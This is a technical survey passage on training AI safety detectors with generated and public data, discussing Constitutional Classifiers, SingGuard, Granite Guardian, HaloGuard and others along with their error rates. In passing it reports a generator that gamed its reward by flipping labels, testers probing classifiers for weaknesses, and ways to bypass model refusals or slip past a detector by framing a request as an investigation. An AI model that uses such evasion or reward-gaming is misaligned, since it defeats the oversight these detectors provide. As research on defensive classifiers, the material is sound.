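Examples from one template tend to sound alike. Ilin and colleagues addressed this in three steps, starting from a risk taxonomy and human-written examples, with particular attention to borderline cases. A language model first listed variations on each concept in the taxonomy. The team then put these variations into templates that imitate real requests, such as requests to a music service, and finally had the requests rewritten in different styles and tones. A single concept, such as self-harm, could appear in many kinds of music request, from blunt to indirect.

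Deduplication removes prompts whose wording is too similar to another prompt's, as measured by a ROUGE score. IBM's sample configuration sets the threshold at 1.0, the highest possible score, which seems to mean that it removes only prompts with identical wording. A copy that only swapped "beer" for "lager" would then be kept. A developer who wants a more varied dataset could lower the threshold, but this risks treating a forbidden prompt and an allowed one as duplicates when they differ by a single important word.

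Changing an example's form can also change its label. For example, a translation may soften a threat into a complaint, so the *SingGuard* pipeline rechecks every translated example against the policy.

To get difficult examples, Ilin and colleagues at Apple rewarded a generator for writing text that their detector got wrong. The generator produced unsafe text where it should have produced safe text, and the reverse. This was an easy way to earn the reward, because the detector's answer then counted as a mistake even when it was right. After two rounds, the detector's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.47, from 0.69 before it trained on any of the generated examples.

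With a generator that the team had only fine-tuned on difficult examples, without the reward, the detector's F1 fell to 0.57, but its precision averaged over all possible thresholds rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The detector ranked prompts by risk better than before but separated them less well at its existing threshold. Resetting the threshold might have recovered much of the lost F1.

### Anthropic's constitution

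Anthropic's own products have used detectors trained on generated data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written policy, called a constitution, that lists categories of forbidden and allowed content in ordinary language. A "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, writes prompts for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each prompt. Another model removes any refusals. The team then creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise changing the form of the existing ones, and adds ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

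One of the constitutions covers chemical weapons. Its allowed side is much longer than its forbidden side and has three parts:

| Part of the constitution | Examples | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Making, purifying or obtaining listed chemicals | Forbidden |
| Harmless chemistry | How soap is made; the chemistry of cooking | Allowed |
| Harm unrelated to chemical weapons | Making a fake ID; running a Ponzi scheme | Allowed |
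| Harmless topics outside chemistry | Purifying natural gas; scaling up farm production | Allowed |

A request for a fake ID is labeled as allowed because this detector is meant only to stop chemical weapons, and Claude's own training is supposed to deal with other harmful requests. Entries such as "purification of natural gas" use words from the forbidden list in a harmless setting, to teach the detector that the words alone do not make a request dangerous. One entry is about improving concentration at work, presumably because the forbidden list mentions concentrating chemical agents.

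Sharma and colleagues tested whether the allowed categories mattered by training detectors without them but keeping the contractors' harmless conversations. Including the allowed categories improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Leaving out any one of the three allowed parts also made the detectors worse. Allowed examples help catch forbidden text because developers set the threshold to keep false positives below a limit. If a detector gives harmless chemistry questions high scores, they have to raise the threshold, and more forbidden text gets through.

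An early prototype detector was far too strict, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version for the same constitution refused about 1.74%. The team had expanded the allowed categories, adjusted the thresholds and increased the variety of the data, among other changes, so the effect of each change is unknown.

The improved method also produced the chemical-weapons detectors. Their false positive rate depended heavily on who was asking:

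| Test material | Harmless text blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without the detectors |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from chatbot users | 3.4% more than without the detectors |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% |

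An ordinary user would rarely notice these detectors, but they might block one in four of a research chemist's questions. The real figure could be lower, because GPQA questions are exam problems and not a sample of what chemists ask, but the contrast with MMLU is still large enough to matter.

Sharma and colleagues think the detectors lack the expertise to judge advanced material. As evidence, they found that larger detectors generally made fewer false positives on both sets of questions when robustness stayed the same. The constitution may be another cause. Its allowed chemistry leans towards household products, school laboratories and everyday industry, while its forbidden chemistry is inherently advanced, so a detector trained on it could learn to treat technical difficulty as a sign of danger. Both explanations could be true, and the second would be easy to test by adding graduate-level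 topics to the allowed list, generating examples and retraining. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives by adding categories that an earlier version had wrongly refused.

A detector can also inherit an unwanted standard from the model it is built from. Sharma and colleagues got better results from a base model, which has had no safety training, than from one already trained to be harmless. They suspect that the earlier training taught the harmless model a broader standard, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful, which interferes with the narrower rule in the constitution.

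The two-stage system that replaced these detectors uses data generated in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.05% flag rate for the system in a shadow deployment, where a detector scores conversations without blocking them. That rate includes any correct flags, so the false positive rate should be no higher. The system is also far cheaper to run than the first generation, which increased computing costs by 23.7%. Testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, and Anthropic knows of no method that defeats it in all cases.

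These results show that generated data can train a practical detector for a narrow policy. Cunningham and colleagues credit the gains between generations to the system's design, so the results aren't evidence that the data improved. The 0.05% figure is an average over ordinary traffic. The first generation's average was also low, and it didn't reflect that generation's problem with advanced chemistry.

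### Paired examples from 74 generators

Anthropic suggests that examples aimed at the exact boundary between allowed and forbidden content could make its detectors more accurate. Paired examples are one way to target that boundary. Röttger and colleagues wrote their pairs by hand for a small test, but a generator can produce them in bulk.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, did this for a detector that protects AI agents. It comes from the Chinese company Ant Group and looks for problems such as stolen passwords, destructive commands and requests that waste computing power. The policy divides these into 185 narrow variants, each with a sample pair. Four of them, paraphrased, are:

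| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Print pi to a million decimal places | List the first 100 digits of pi |
| Write 50,000 words on the history of quantum mechanics | Write a 5,000-word review of quantum mechanics |
| Turn off the firewall | Check whether the firewall is running |
| Reset the device to its factory state | How can I clear the cache without losing data? |

A detector can't separate the requests in the first three pairs by topic, so it has to use how much the user wants or what the user wants done. The fourth pair is weaker because its two requests share almost no words, and a detector could classify them correctly by memorising "factory". Even a good pair gives only one example of an acceptable request and one of an unacceptable request. The table doesn't show whether a request for 20,000 words is acceptable, so the policy has to specify that.

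Li and colleagues used 74 openly available generators to avoid copying the habits of a single model. Each generator wrote pairs for each variant, which meant up to 11,840 requests for the 160 variants that concern prompts. The team then took one forbidden example per generator and variant and had the generators write new pairs based on it. They kept about 1,000 examples per variant from this second round, balanced across generators so that the most productive ones would not dominate.

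A separate model labelled every example, and the team discarded those whose label differed from the intended one. The team then removed near-duplicates within the forbidden and allowed groups, but not across them, because that would have split up the pairs. After translation into 132 languages and a final check by a larger model, 935,405 prompts remained, 54% of them harmless.

Using 74 generators probably makes the wording more varied, but it does less than one might expect from the number to keep all the examples from being judged by the same standard. Thirty of the generators are from Alibaba's Qwen family, as are the model that labelled the examples, the model that made the final check, and the model fine-tuned to make the detector. Even examples written by other companies' models were kept only if two Qwen models agreed with their labels. If Qwen models misjudge what counts as a dangerous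 command, for example, the dataset will contain the same mistakes.

The 9-billion-parameter version of the detector has an F1 of 96.95 on the team's own test of prompts, compared with 84.76 for the best competitor. On a test adapted from five other groups' datasets, its score is 91.29 and its lead shrinks from about 12 points to 7. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be inflated because they wrote the taxonomy, the training data and most of the tests.

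The false positive rate differs more between the two tests than F1 does. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the detector wrongly flags about 4% of the allowed prompts in the team's own test and about a third of those in the adapted one. That is disappointing, because the pairs in its training data are there largely to prevent false positives. But the allowed prompts in the adapted test are much harder than ordinary traffic. They come from collections of attacks and count as allowed only because most of a panel of seven models classified them as harmless. The competitor with the best F1 flagged nearly three-quarters of them.

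The experiments do not show how much either idea contributed. Li and colleagues compared training on the first round of examples, the second round and both together, and found differences of only a point or two in F1 on their own tests. They did not vary the number of generators or train a version without the allowed half of each pair. A developer with a limited budget therefore cannot tell from these results whether 74 generators are better than five.

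### What a generator will not or may not write

Safety training interferes with a generator's ability to write forbidden examples. Developers can filter out open refusals. Sharma and colleagues found refusals even in the output of their helpful-only model, along with off-topic answers, and they consider it crucial to remove both.

Failures are worse when they give no warning. For some risks, the open models that Baracaldo and colleagues used could not easily produce forbidden prompts. An earlier version of the pipeline, which did not consult the policy, produced harmless prompts instead and did not flag them. The current version catches more of these harmless prompts because it checks each one against the policy. When a category had too few examples, the team added more sample questions to the generator's instructions. Counting the examples that pass the filters in each category is a simple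 way to spot the problem. A generator may also write something that is unsafe by its own standards but not by the policy's, which a refusal filter won't detect.

Anthropic can avoid many refusals because it has its own helpful-only model. Most developers don't have one, but they can fine-tune an open model to comply, as Ilin and colleagues suggest. They then have to prevent anyone else from getting access to a model that writes harmful text on request.

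Licences limit which models developers can use to generate examples, just as they limit the use of public datasets, so a developer may have no right to use the strongest generator for a subject. Baracaldo and colleagues warn developers to pick a model whose terms permit training on its output. Their sample configuration uses Mixtral, an open model from Mistral.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that creating or possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, and that this rules out using even simulated material to test a model. A developer would need legal advice before generating anything in this category, including text. Public datasets are also scarce, so neither source can make up for the lack of the other. OpenAI relies partly on specialists. It checks uploads against a library of known material and uses a detector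 from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find uncatalogued material.

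## Combining public and synthetic examples in one training set

Many developers train on both public and generated examples because the two have nearly opposite weaknesses. Public prompts show how people write, but their labels follow someone else's standard. Generated prompts can cover every rule in a developer's own policy, including those users rarely break, but they tend to sound alike. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes typical generated prompts as too clean, with uniform grammar and overly explicit requests. A detector trained on them can learn the generator's style instead of the policy. Ilin and colleagues likewise warn that synthetic data may lack the complexity and noise of real data.

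The simplest way to combine public and synthetic examples is to pool them and train on them all at once. Some teams train on one batch after another, and others show the generator public prompts as examples of style. *Fence* (2026), which describes small detectors for particular applications, adds a second model to distinguish generated examples from real ones. This is meant to make the generated text more realistic.

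### OpenAI's public, synthetic and production data

When Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's moderation detector in 2022, they used public data, generated text and real traffic at different stages. They had trouble finding public examples of self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write some. Their template specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level ("average, some errors"), which they chose at random to vary the results. The self-harm template also banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the detector could not rely on it. The team then labelled the texts.

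Once the team had a first version of the detector, they began labelling real traffic. They used the detector to score a large sample, then labelled a mixture of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts with uncertain scores, because random sampling alone would have found few violations. In a test of this approach, about 40% of the selected texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

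Synthetic data also helped to correct the detector's errors. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so the team added training sentences built from templates such as "X is selfish", where X was either a demographic group (hateful) or an object such as a black blanket (harmless). To classify both kinds correctly, the detector had to learn that neither the insult nor the group's name is hateful by itself. Public data had caused a similar problem. The detector gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many hateful examples in the academic datasets were short tweets.

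The team also tried to make the detector ignore the differences between its training texts and real traffic. The method, called domain adversarial training, has four parts:

1. The main part of the detector turns each text into a list of numbers.
2. A classifier uses those numbers to predict which rules the text breaks.
3. A "critic" gives each text a score. It learns to make the average score of the labelled training texts as different as possible from the average score of real traffic.
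4. The main part learns to make the classifier accurate while keeping the gap between those two averages small.

The detector minimises the classification error plus 0.01 times the gap. If even a well-trained critic finds only a small gap, it is hard to tell from the numbers where a text came from, so the classifier has to rely on features that both kinds of text share. The method needs real texts, but they don't need labels.

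Markov and colleagues compared three training sets, each with and without this method, on about 5,500 texts from OpenAI's traffic. Each score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision over all levels of recall (1 is perfect). The averages are calculated from the published scores for eight categories.

| Training data | Average | Average with adversarial training | Self-harm | Self-harm with adversarial training |
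|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Labelled real traffic made the biggest difference, although it was the smallest of the three batches. The synthetic examples raised the average score by 0.07. The score for hateful content rose from 0.42 to 0.55, but the score for graphic violence fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

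When the team used adversarial training with 100,000 unlabelled texts from real traffic, adding synthetic examples to the public data made almost no difference to the average score. A developer who has real traffic but no budget for labelling could therefore try this method before generating tens of thousands of examples. This is only one experiment, though, and modern generators write much better text than GPT-3 did.

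Markov and colleagues added the batches in a fixed order and never removed the synthetic examples from the largest set, so the table doesn't show whether those examples still helped once the detector had enough real ones. In a separate experiment, they generated twice as many examples as they had in their labelled training set and assumed, without checking, that each one matched the label they had requested. Adding these examples made the detector worse. They suspect that wrong labels were the cause, and that earlier studies found such data useful because those studies started with very few labelled examples.

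### Granite Guardian's human-labelled and synthetic data

Granite Guardian, the IBM detector that Baracaldo and colleagues used as a filter, also learned from a mixture. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe three batches of prompts and answers that people labelled:

| Batch | Pairs | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7,000 | HH-RLHF |
| Second | 1,000 | HH-RLHF, limited to pairs that an early version of the detector found difficult |
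| Third | About 2,000 | Language models |

About 80% of these pairs start from a public prompt and 20% from a synthetic one. Language models wrote the answers in all three batches, so even the first two combine public prompts with synthetic answers. The team also collected new labels from three people per pair, which let it apply its own definitions of harm while using HH-RLHF's prompts.

Public data can quickly run out of useful examples. For the second batch, the early detector judged only 409 of about 11,000 remaining answers to be unsafe. The team took 400 of these and 600 uncertain answers that the detector had judged safe.

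The complete training set also contains synthetic examples that nobody labelled by hand, so the 80:20 split does not describe the whole mixture. IBM generated data to fill three gaps: harmless prompts that look harmful, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and errors by systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. For the first gap, IBM gave the generator examples from XSTest's ten categories of harmless prompts and had it write more like them. For the third, the generator wrote incorrect or irrelevant answers to questions whose correct answers were known.

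The 8-billion-parameter version had a higher F1 score than every Llama Guard and ShieldGemma model in the comparison on Aegis, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. It did not beat them all on OpenAI Moderation or on three tests of answers to XSTest prompts. Aegis, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF draw at least partly on HH-RLHF prompts, directly or through another dataset. Familiarity with that style of prompt may have helped, although HH-RLHF is popular enough that some competitors probably had the same advantage.

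IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* credits much of the detector's ability to the quality of its training data, both human-labelled and synthetic. That is plausible, but the main experiments compare the finished detector with other companies' detectors, so they don't show how much either kind of data contributed.

### HaloGuard's policy files

Astroware's HaloGuard, released in July 2026, relies much more on generated data. The team first wrote 46 policy files, 29 on harmful topics, such as fraud or violence, and 17 on ordinary subjects, such as programming or cooking. The files contain 490 categories, which are divided into 2,940 subcategories. The generator works through the subcategories one at a time, so the team can count the examples for each and fill any gaps.

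Each file on a harmful topic describes what to block and which related requests to allow. Its subcategories list words that harmful and harmless requests share, and the harmless requests that a detector is most likely to get wrong. For example, one subcategory in the violence file covers choosing and using substances that help a fire spread. Its shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and its harmless requests include analysing a fire investigation report and learning about fire science.

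These lists specify which allowed examples the generator should write. A generator asked only for "safe prompts about fire" might produce questions about barbecues, which would do little to train a detector to handle a forensic scientist's questions.

### Borrowing style without borrowing labels

The team also collected about 161,000 outside prompts, mostly from public datasets. Their main purpose is to show the generator how real requests look. The process works roughly as follows:

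1. The pipeline finds an outside prompt related to the subcategory.
2. The generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart, both with the length, tone and vocabulary of the outside prompt.
3. The policy file determines the label of each new prompt.
4. Automatic checks reject or rewrite prompts that don't fit their labels.

Suppose a prompt from an outside dataset is a hurried question without capital letters. The generator might write two new questions in that style, one about how investigators find accelerants after a fire and one from someone planning arson. Even if the original dataset labelled its prompt harmful, that label would not affect either new example. Because both examples have the same style, the detector can't use missing capitals to tell them apart.

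Generated prompts also tend to be longer than requested. The team compensates by asking for shorter ones and keeps very short prompts from being expanded.

Public data also has a second, smaller role. *HaloGuard 1.0* explains that outside prompts can be added to the training data as "hard negatives", allowed prompts that a detector could easily mistake for forbidden ones. These prompts have to match the policy files, so the original dataset still doesn't determine which prompts are allowed.

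The outside prompts are less natural than the method's description suggests. The largest source is WildGuardMix, with 49,550 prompts. Language models wrote most of that dataset, so a generator that imitates it is often imitating another model's output. Only 10,685 prompts, or 7%, come from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain messages from chatbot users. Their influence is probably greater than 7%, because the pipeline samples evenly across sources and limits the weight of the largest ones.

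### Two kinds of harmless example

The finished dataset has 1,259,451 examples in 46 languages, and nearly two-thirds of them are harmless:

| Type of example | Number | Share | What it teaches the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | What to flag |
| Harmless but near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | To allow legitimate requests about sensitive topics |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% | To allow everyday requests |

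The team uses two kinds of harmless example because detectors raise false alarms for different reasons. Some false alarms occur near a policy boundary. For example, a journalist asking about a terrorist attack uses many of the same words as someone planning one, and a detector trained on those words only in harmful prompts is likely to flag both. Adding thousands of recipes to the training data would not help, because they don't give the detector harmless examples of the word "bomb".

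Other false alarms do not involve a sensitive topic. A detector may flag an angry complaint about a late parcel because of its tone, or a spreadsheet question because of its unusual formatting. Examples about terrorism and chemical weapons would not fix this problem. A detector trained on too few ordinary requests may flag anything unfamiliar.

For the boundary examples, the team wrote a harmless counterpart to every harmful subcategory, and the build fails if one is missing. Each counterpart approaches the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or medicine, and refers to real statutes, cases or organisations. The pipeline also makes many of the ordinary examples harder by steering them towards phrases that resemble harmful ones.

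The best proportions are unknown because no experiment compares different ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a target of 30% ordinary examples for an English-only version, but they make up 7.9% of the English examples in the release. The nearest evidence is from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that removing any of the three groups of allowed topics made their chemical-weapons detectors worse. This supports including varied harmless examples, but it doesn't show how many of each kind a general detector needs.

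### HaloGuard's results

The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public tests. The best competing average is 87.0, from a version of the PolyGuard detector with 7 billion parameters. Four of the tests, however, come from datasets that also supplied prompts for HaloGuard's generator:

| Test | Also a source of HaloGuard's prompts? | HaloGuard 0.8B | PolyGuard 7B |
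|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, first version | Yes | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 87.9 | 86.3 |
| ToxicChat | Yes | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 95.9 | 88.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 83.7 | 74.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | No | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The team used only the training portions of those four datasets, so the generator should not have seen the test prompts. But the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts and probably resemble them, while a company's own users may write quite differently. Competing detectors can have the same advantage, since WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, but that doesn't make the scores a better guide to performance on new traffic.

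HaloGuard leads PolyGuard by an average of about 4.5 points on the four tests with a shared source and 3.2 points on the other three. The 3.2-point lead comes entirely from OpenAI Moderation. The other two tests in that group, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on both. OpenAI Moderation is therefore the only test that has no shared source and can reveal false positives. HaloGuard beats the best competitor there by 2.7 points, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a lead on seven independent tests.

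The results for the larger version, with 4 billion parameters, are also inconsistent:

| Detector | False positive rate | Share of harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| HaloGuard 4B, according to the abstract and one table | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| HaloGuard 4B, according to the main results table | 4.7% | 7.7% |

(The abstract gives only the false positive rate. The 9.6% comes from the table that agrees with it.)

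The two sets of figures lead to opposite conclusions about the larger model. It raises fewer false alarms but misses just as much if the first set is right, whereas it misses less and raises slightly more false alarms if the second is. An operator would have to test both models to find out what the extra computing power improves.

The detector also performs much worse on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. Although the detector was trained on examples in 46 languages, its smaller model wrongly flags 23.9% of harmless prompts on average, and 68.5% of those in the Indic group.

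### Which experiments separate the sources

HaloGuard's mixture produced a competitive detector, but the team did not train a version without the public prompts, so it is unclear whether they helped. The team also did not test the paired or ordinary examples separately.

Other experiments vary the training data without separating public from synthetic text. *GSPR* (2025), which presents a detector that reasons about safety policies, compares three increasingly large mixtures and finds that adding sources generally improves results. But the smallest mixture already includes WildGuardMix, which is mostly synthetic, so the experiment tests the value of variety. Variety doesn't always help, since Lin and colleagues got worse results from pooling six older datasets than from using the best one. Rao and colleagues came closer to separating public from synthetic text by removing the real users'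 prompts from WildGuardMix, which mainly lowered the score on ToxicChat.

The most direct comparison is in *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector for health advice, good or bad, in chatbots' answers. Existing datasets contained sentences from medical papers and online health communities, which don't sound much like a chatbot. For each sentence, the team asked a Llama model what question might have produced it, then had the same model answer that question. This produced new text on a similar subject in a chatbot's style.

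The generated texts often no longer fit the labels of the texts they were based on. Of 6,147 texts generated from real health advice, only 2,343 still counted as advice. The team therefore grouped similar texts, had a person label one typical text from each group, and gave the rest of the group the same label.

Cheng and colleagues trained the same small model on different combinations and tested it on 402 benchmark texts and 5,000 texts from real use. Only eight of the 5,000 contained health advice. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates:

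| Training data | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark F1 | False alarms in real use | Advice missed in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 81.3% | 83.9 | 194 | 1 of 8 |
| Synthetic only | 82.1% | 83.6 | 123 | 0 of 8 |
| Real and synthetic, pooled | 80.6% | 82.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Real health texts and synthetic general texts | 75.6% | 78.0 | 35 | 3 of 8 |
| The mixture in the row above, followed by synthetic health texts | 85.3% | 87.4 | 143 | 0 of 8 |

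Simply pooling the real and synthetic data did not help. The pooled detector classified three fewer benchmark texts correctly than the one trained on real data alone, and six fewer than the one trained on synthetic data alone. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that pooling is harmful, but it also doesn't support the idea that adding sources automatically improves a detector.

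Training in two stages worked best on the benchmark, giving 16 more correct answers than training on real data alone. The choice of data for each stage seems to matter, because accuracy fell back to 81.3% when the team generated the first stage's synthetic texts from health advice and the second stage's from other texts.

In real use, the detector from the first stage alone had by far the fewest false alarms. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because it had seen the widest range of texts. A simpler explanation is that it was less likely to flag any text, since it also missed three of the eight pieces of advice and had the lowest recall on the benchmark, at 72.2%. Comparing the detectors at thresholds that give equal recall would help settle the question, but eight examples are too few for a reliable comparison.

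Other developers could repeat this comparison with their own policies. Cheng and colleagues' training runs typically took less than half a day, and the whole method can run on a single graphics processor. Finding enough forbidden examples in real traffic to measure recall is harder. Labelling high-scoring and uncertain texts, as Markov and colleagues did, can find them faster, but the developer should also label a random sample. Otherwise the test will leave out violations that the current detector gives low scores.

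## How synthetic examples depart from the policy

Synthetic training data can be faulty even when the policy is clear and the prompt is well written. Some faults cause policy mismatches, where the label is wrong, and others cause distribution gaps, where the text is unlike real traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* is an unusually good source on both because the Astroware team recorded many of the faults it found while building its dataset.

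### The generator's own idea of "unsafe"

Baracaldo and colleagues warn that simply asking a language model for "unsafe" examples produces texts that "reflect the generating model's alignment, not the target policy". Alignment here means the standards the model acquired in its safety training.

Their two alcohol policies show the consequence. A typical generator asked for unsafe questions about alcohol would probably write about drunk driving and teenagers with fake IDs, not an adult asking for a good wine bar. Where the law bans alcohol, the wine bar question is forbidden too, but a detector trained without examples of it labelled unsafe would probably let it through.

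A cautious generator causes the opposite error. If it writes questions about maximum doses as unsafe examples, a pharmacy's detector trained on them will block customers who ask such questions.

Putting the policy into the prompt helps, but the generator still has to interpret it. For example, IBM's first policy forbids encouraging minors to drink. A generator has to decide whether a joke about needing a beer after an exam counts, and it may repeat a wrong decision in thousands of examples.

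Models also have consistent biases when they assign labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few texts as abusive across several datasets and prompts. The researchers linked this bias to training data in which most texts were harmless.

Adding a second model may not reveal such a leaning. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared labels from several models with human labels and found that the models agreed more with each other than with the people, which random variation could not explain.

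### Refusals stored as examples

Generators sometimes refuse, and a pipeline that saves every output will save the refusal as if it were an example. The Astroware team searched for refusals using typical English phrases. The search missed a Swahili refusal, which entered the data with a harmless label.

That label did little damage by itself, since a refusal is harmless text. However, the refusal took the place of a real example, so counting examples would have overstated how well the data covered that topic in Swahili. A refusal labeled harmful is worse, and *HaloGuard 1.0* lists this among the errors its checks have to catch. Enough of them could teach a detector that apologetic Swahili, or Swahili in general, is dangerous. The risk is greatest for response detectors, because they routinely read chatbots' refusals.

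Discarding refusals causes a different problem, because it removes forbidden examples while keeping the allowed ones. When the team translated its data, models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, with higher rates in languages that have little training data. The lost examples were probably the most explicit, which would leave the detector with mostly mild violations to learn from in those languages.

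Refusals can also depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models on a standard set of sentences for translation research. One English sentence, about an apartment exploding when an official arrived, was translated correctly into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target was Czech. Gaps like this are unrelated to any policy, so a developer can't predict them by reading the policy.

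Researchers have tried several ways around refusals:

- **Fine-tuning the translator.** In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta fine-tuned a Llama model on translation examples. Its refusal rate fell in all 17 languages. In a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused, annotators found that the new version had translated every one.
- **Removing the harmful words.** Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, had a model replace the dangerous words in English prompts with placeholders such as "illicit substance". The model translated the resulting template and then filled the gaps in the new language. Filling them with harmless words produced an allowed counterpart.
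- **Using a conventional translator.** *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) sent unsafe texts to Google's translation service, which rarely refuses, and used a language model for the rest.

The last method was designed for training chatbots and would be risky for a detector. If one system translated the unsafe texts and another the safe ones, the detector could learn to recognise the translator's style. Translating both classes with the same system avoids this.

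### What translation changes

A translator that doesn't refuse can still change the request it translates. The Astroware team checks its harmful translations for changes such as softened requests, vaguer intent and prompts shortened into summaries. If a request for help breaking into an ex-partner's phone becomes a question about how phone security works but keeps its "forbidden" label, the detector learns to flag an innocent question. The detector may then be stricter in that language than in English, although the policy is the same.

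Labels can also become too mild. Neuwinger and colleagues label the English original and apply that label to every translation and variation. They also replace generic terms with local ones, such as the name of an extremist group, and acknowledge that this can make a prompt more severe than its label suggests. *CREST* (2025), which describes a detector trained on translated data, also acknowledges that translation can lose cultural cues that affect how toxic a text seems.

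Translation models also tend to tidy up the writing. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a terse internet request becomes a polished sentence, and slang disappears. The team now tells the model to identify each prompt's tone before translating and to keep it. Some outputs were not usable translations. One model got stuck repeating itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output, and other outputs were translations of the instructions instead of the prompt.

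### Allowed examples that contain forbidden detail

The most useful allowed examples are close to the policy boundary, so a generator can easily cross it by accident. A generator asked for a harmless prompt about arson might write one that begins with how investigators detect accelerants and ends by asking which accelerant is hardest to detect. Labeling this prompt "allowed" trains the detector to accept such questions if they mention an investigation, so someone planning arson could mention one to avoid being flagged.

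The Astroware team added a check for this problem. If the examples meant to be harmless for one topic keep turning into usable instructions, the team treats this as a sign that the policy file or the generation prompt is badly written.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often experts accept such labels. They collected 15 sets of ratings, in 11 languages, from people with experience in AI safety or content moderation. Each set covered 20 prompts labelled harmful and 20 labelled benign. Many of the benign prompts were harmful templates refilled with harmless words.

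| Assigned label | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed | Unsure or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 273 (91.0%) | 11 (3.7%) | 16 (5.3%) |
| Benign | 196 (65.3%) | 57 (19.0%) | 47 (15.7%) |

The experts rejected benign labels about five times as often as harmful ones, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful. If every rejected label was wrong and all the others were right, 57 of the 346 harmful prompts would have a benign label. A detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would then miss 16% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag 4% of the harmless ones.

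The study is small, with one or two raters per language, and some disagreements may reflect different readings of the instructions. Raters accepted 158 of 160 labels (99%) in English and German but only 71% in the other nine languages. Translation errors or stricter raters could explain the difference.

Other supposedly safe data may have the same fault. When the team ran its judge model on OR-Bench, a public test of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, the judge rated about 20% of the prompts as harmful.

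### Text that is too clean, too long or too similar

HaloGuard's overlong prompts are an example of a distribution gap. The Astroware team sorts prompts into length bands, and its generators tended to write prompts about one band too long. If all the examples are too long, the detector is trained on few prompts of three or four words. If only the harmful ones are too long, the detector can learn to treat length as a sign of harm.

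Generators also have favourite words. Neuwinger and colleagues counted what their model put into the gaps in its templates. The overall variety was high, and no term made up more than 1% of the harmful entries in any language. But some kinds of gap produced a lot of repetition:

- "Elena" made up 2.7% of the first names across 35 languages, and the 20 most common names made up 16.4%. They included Elara, Lyra and Kaelen, which are typical of machine-written fiction.
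- Where a template in the test data called for a software vulnerability, the model chose EternalBlue, a well-known flaw in Windows, 11.9% of the time.
- Where a template in the training data called for a minor's age, it chose 14 in 15.6% of cases.

The team thinks the repeated names are unlikely to matter, because a character's name doesn't change how harmful a prompt is. That is reasonable as long as the names are equally common in allowed examples. The repeated vulnerability is more worrying. If "EternalBlue" appears in the training data mostly in requests for attacks, the detector may flag an administrator who asks how to patch it.

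*Fence* shows an extreme version of this problem. Its developers at JPMorgan had real customer queries, all of them safe, and generated the unsafe ones, so a training example was synthetic exactly when it was unsafe. The team used an optimiser to revise the prompt for its real-or-synthetic check, and after one round the prompt had become a check for harmful text.

A detector trained on this data could make the reverse substitution and flag text because it sounds generated. It would then let through almost every query from a real person, including the unsafe ones. One result looks much like this. The team tested a detector for off-topic questions on 200 real queries, 46 of which were unsafe:

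| Detector | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text from a single round of generation | 0.45 | 73% |
| Trained on text refined to look more realistic | 0.66 | 76% |
| Calls every query safe (calculated) | 0.44 | 77% |

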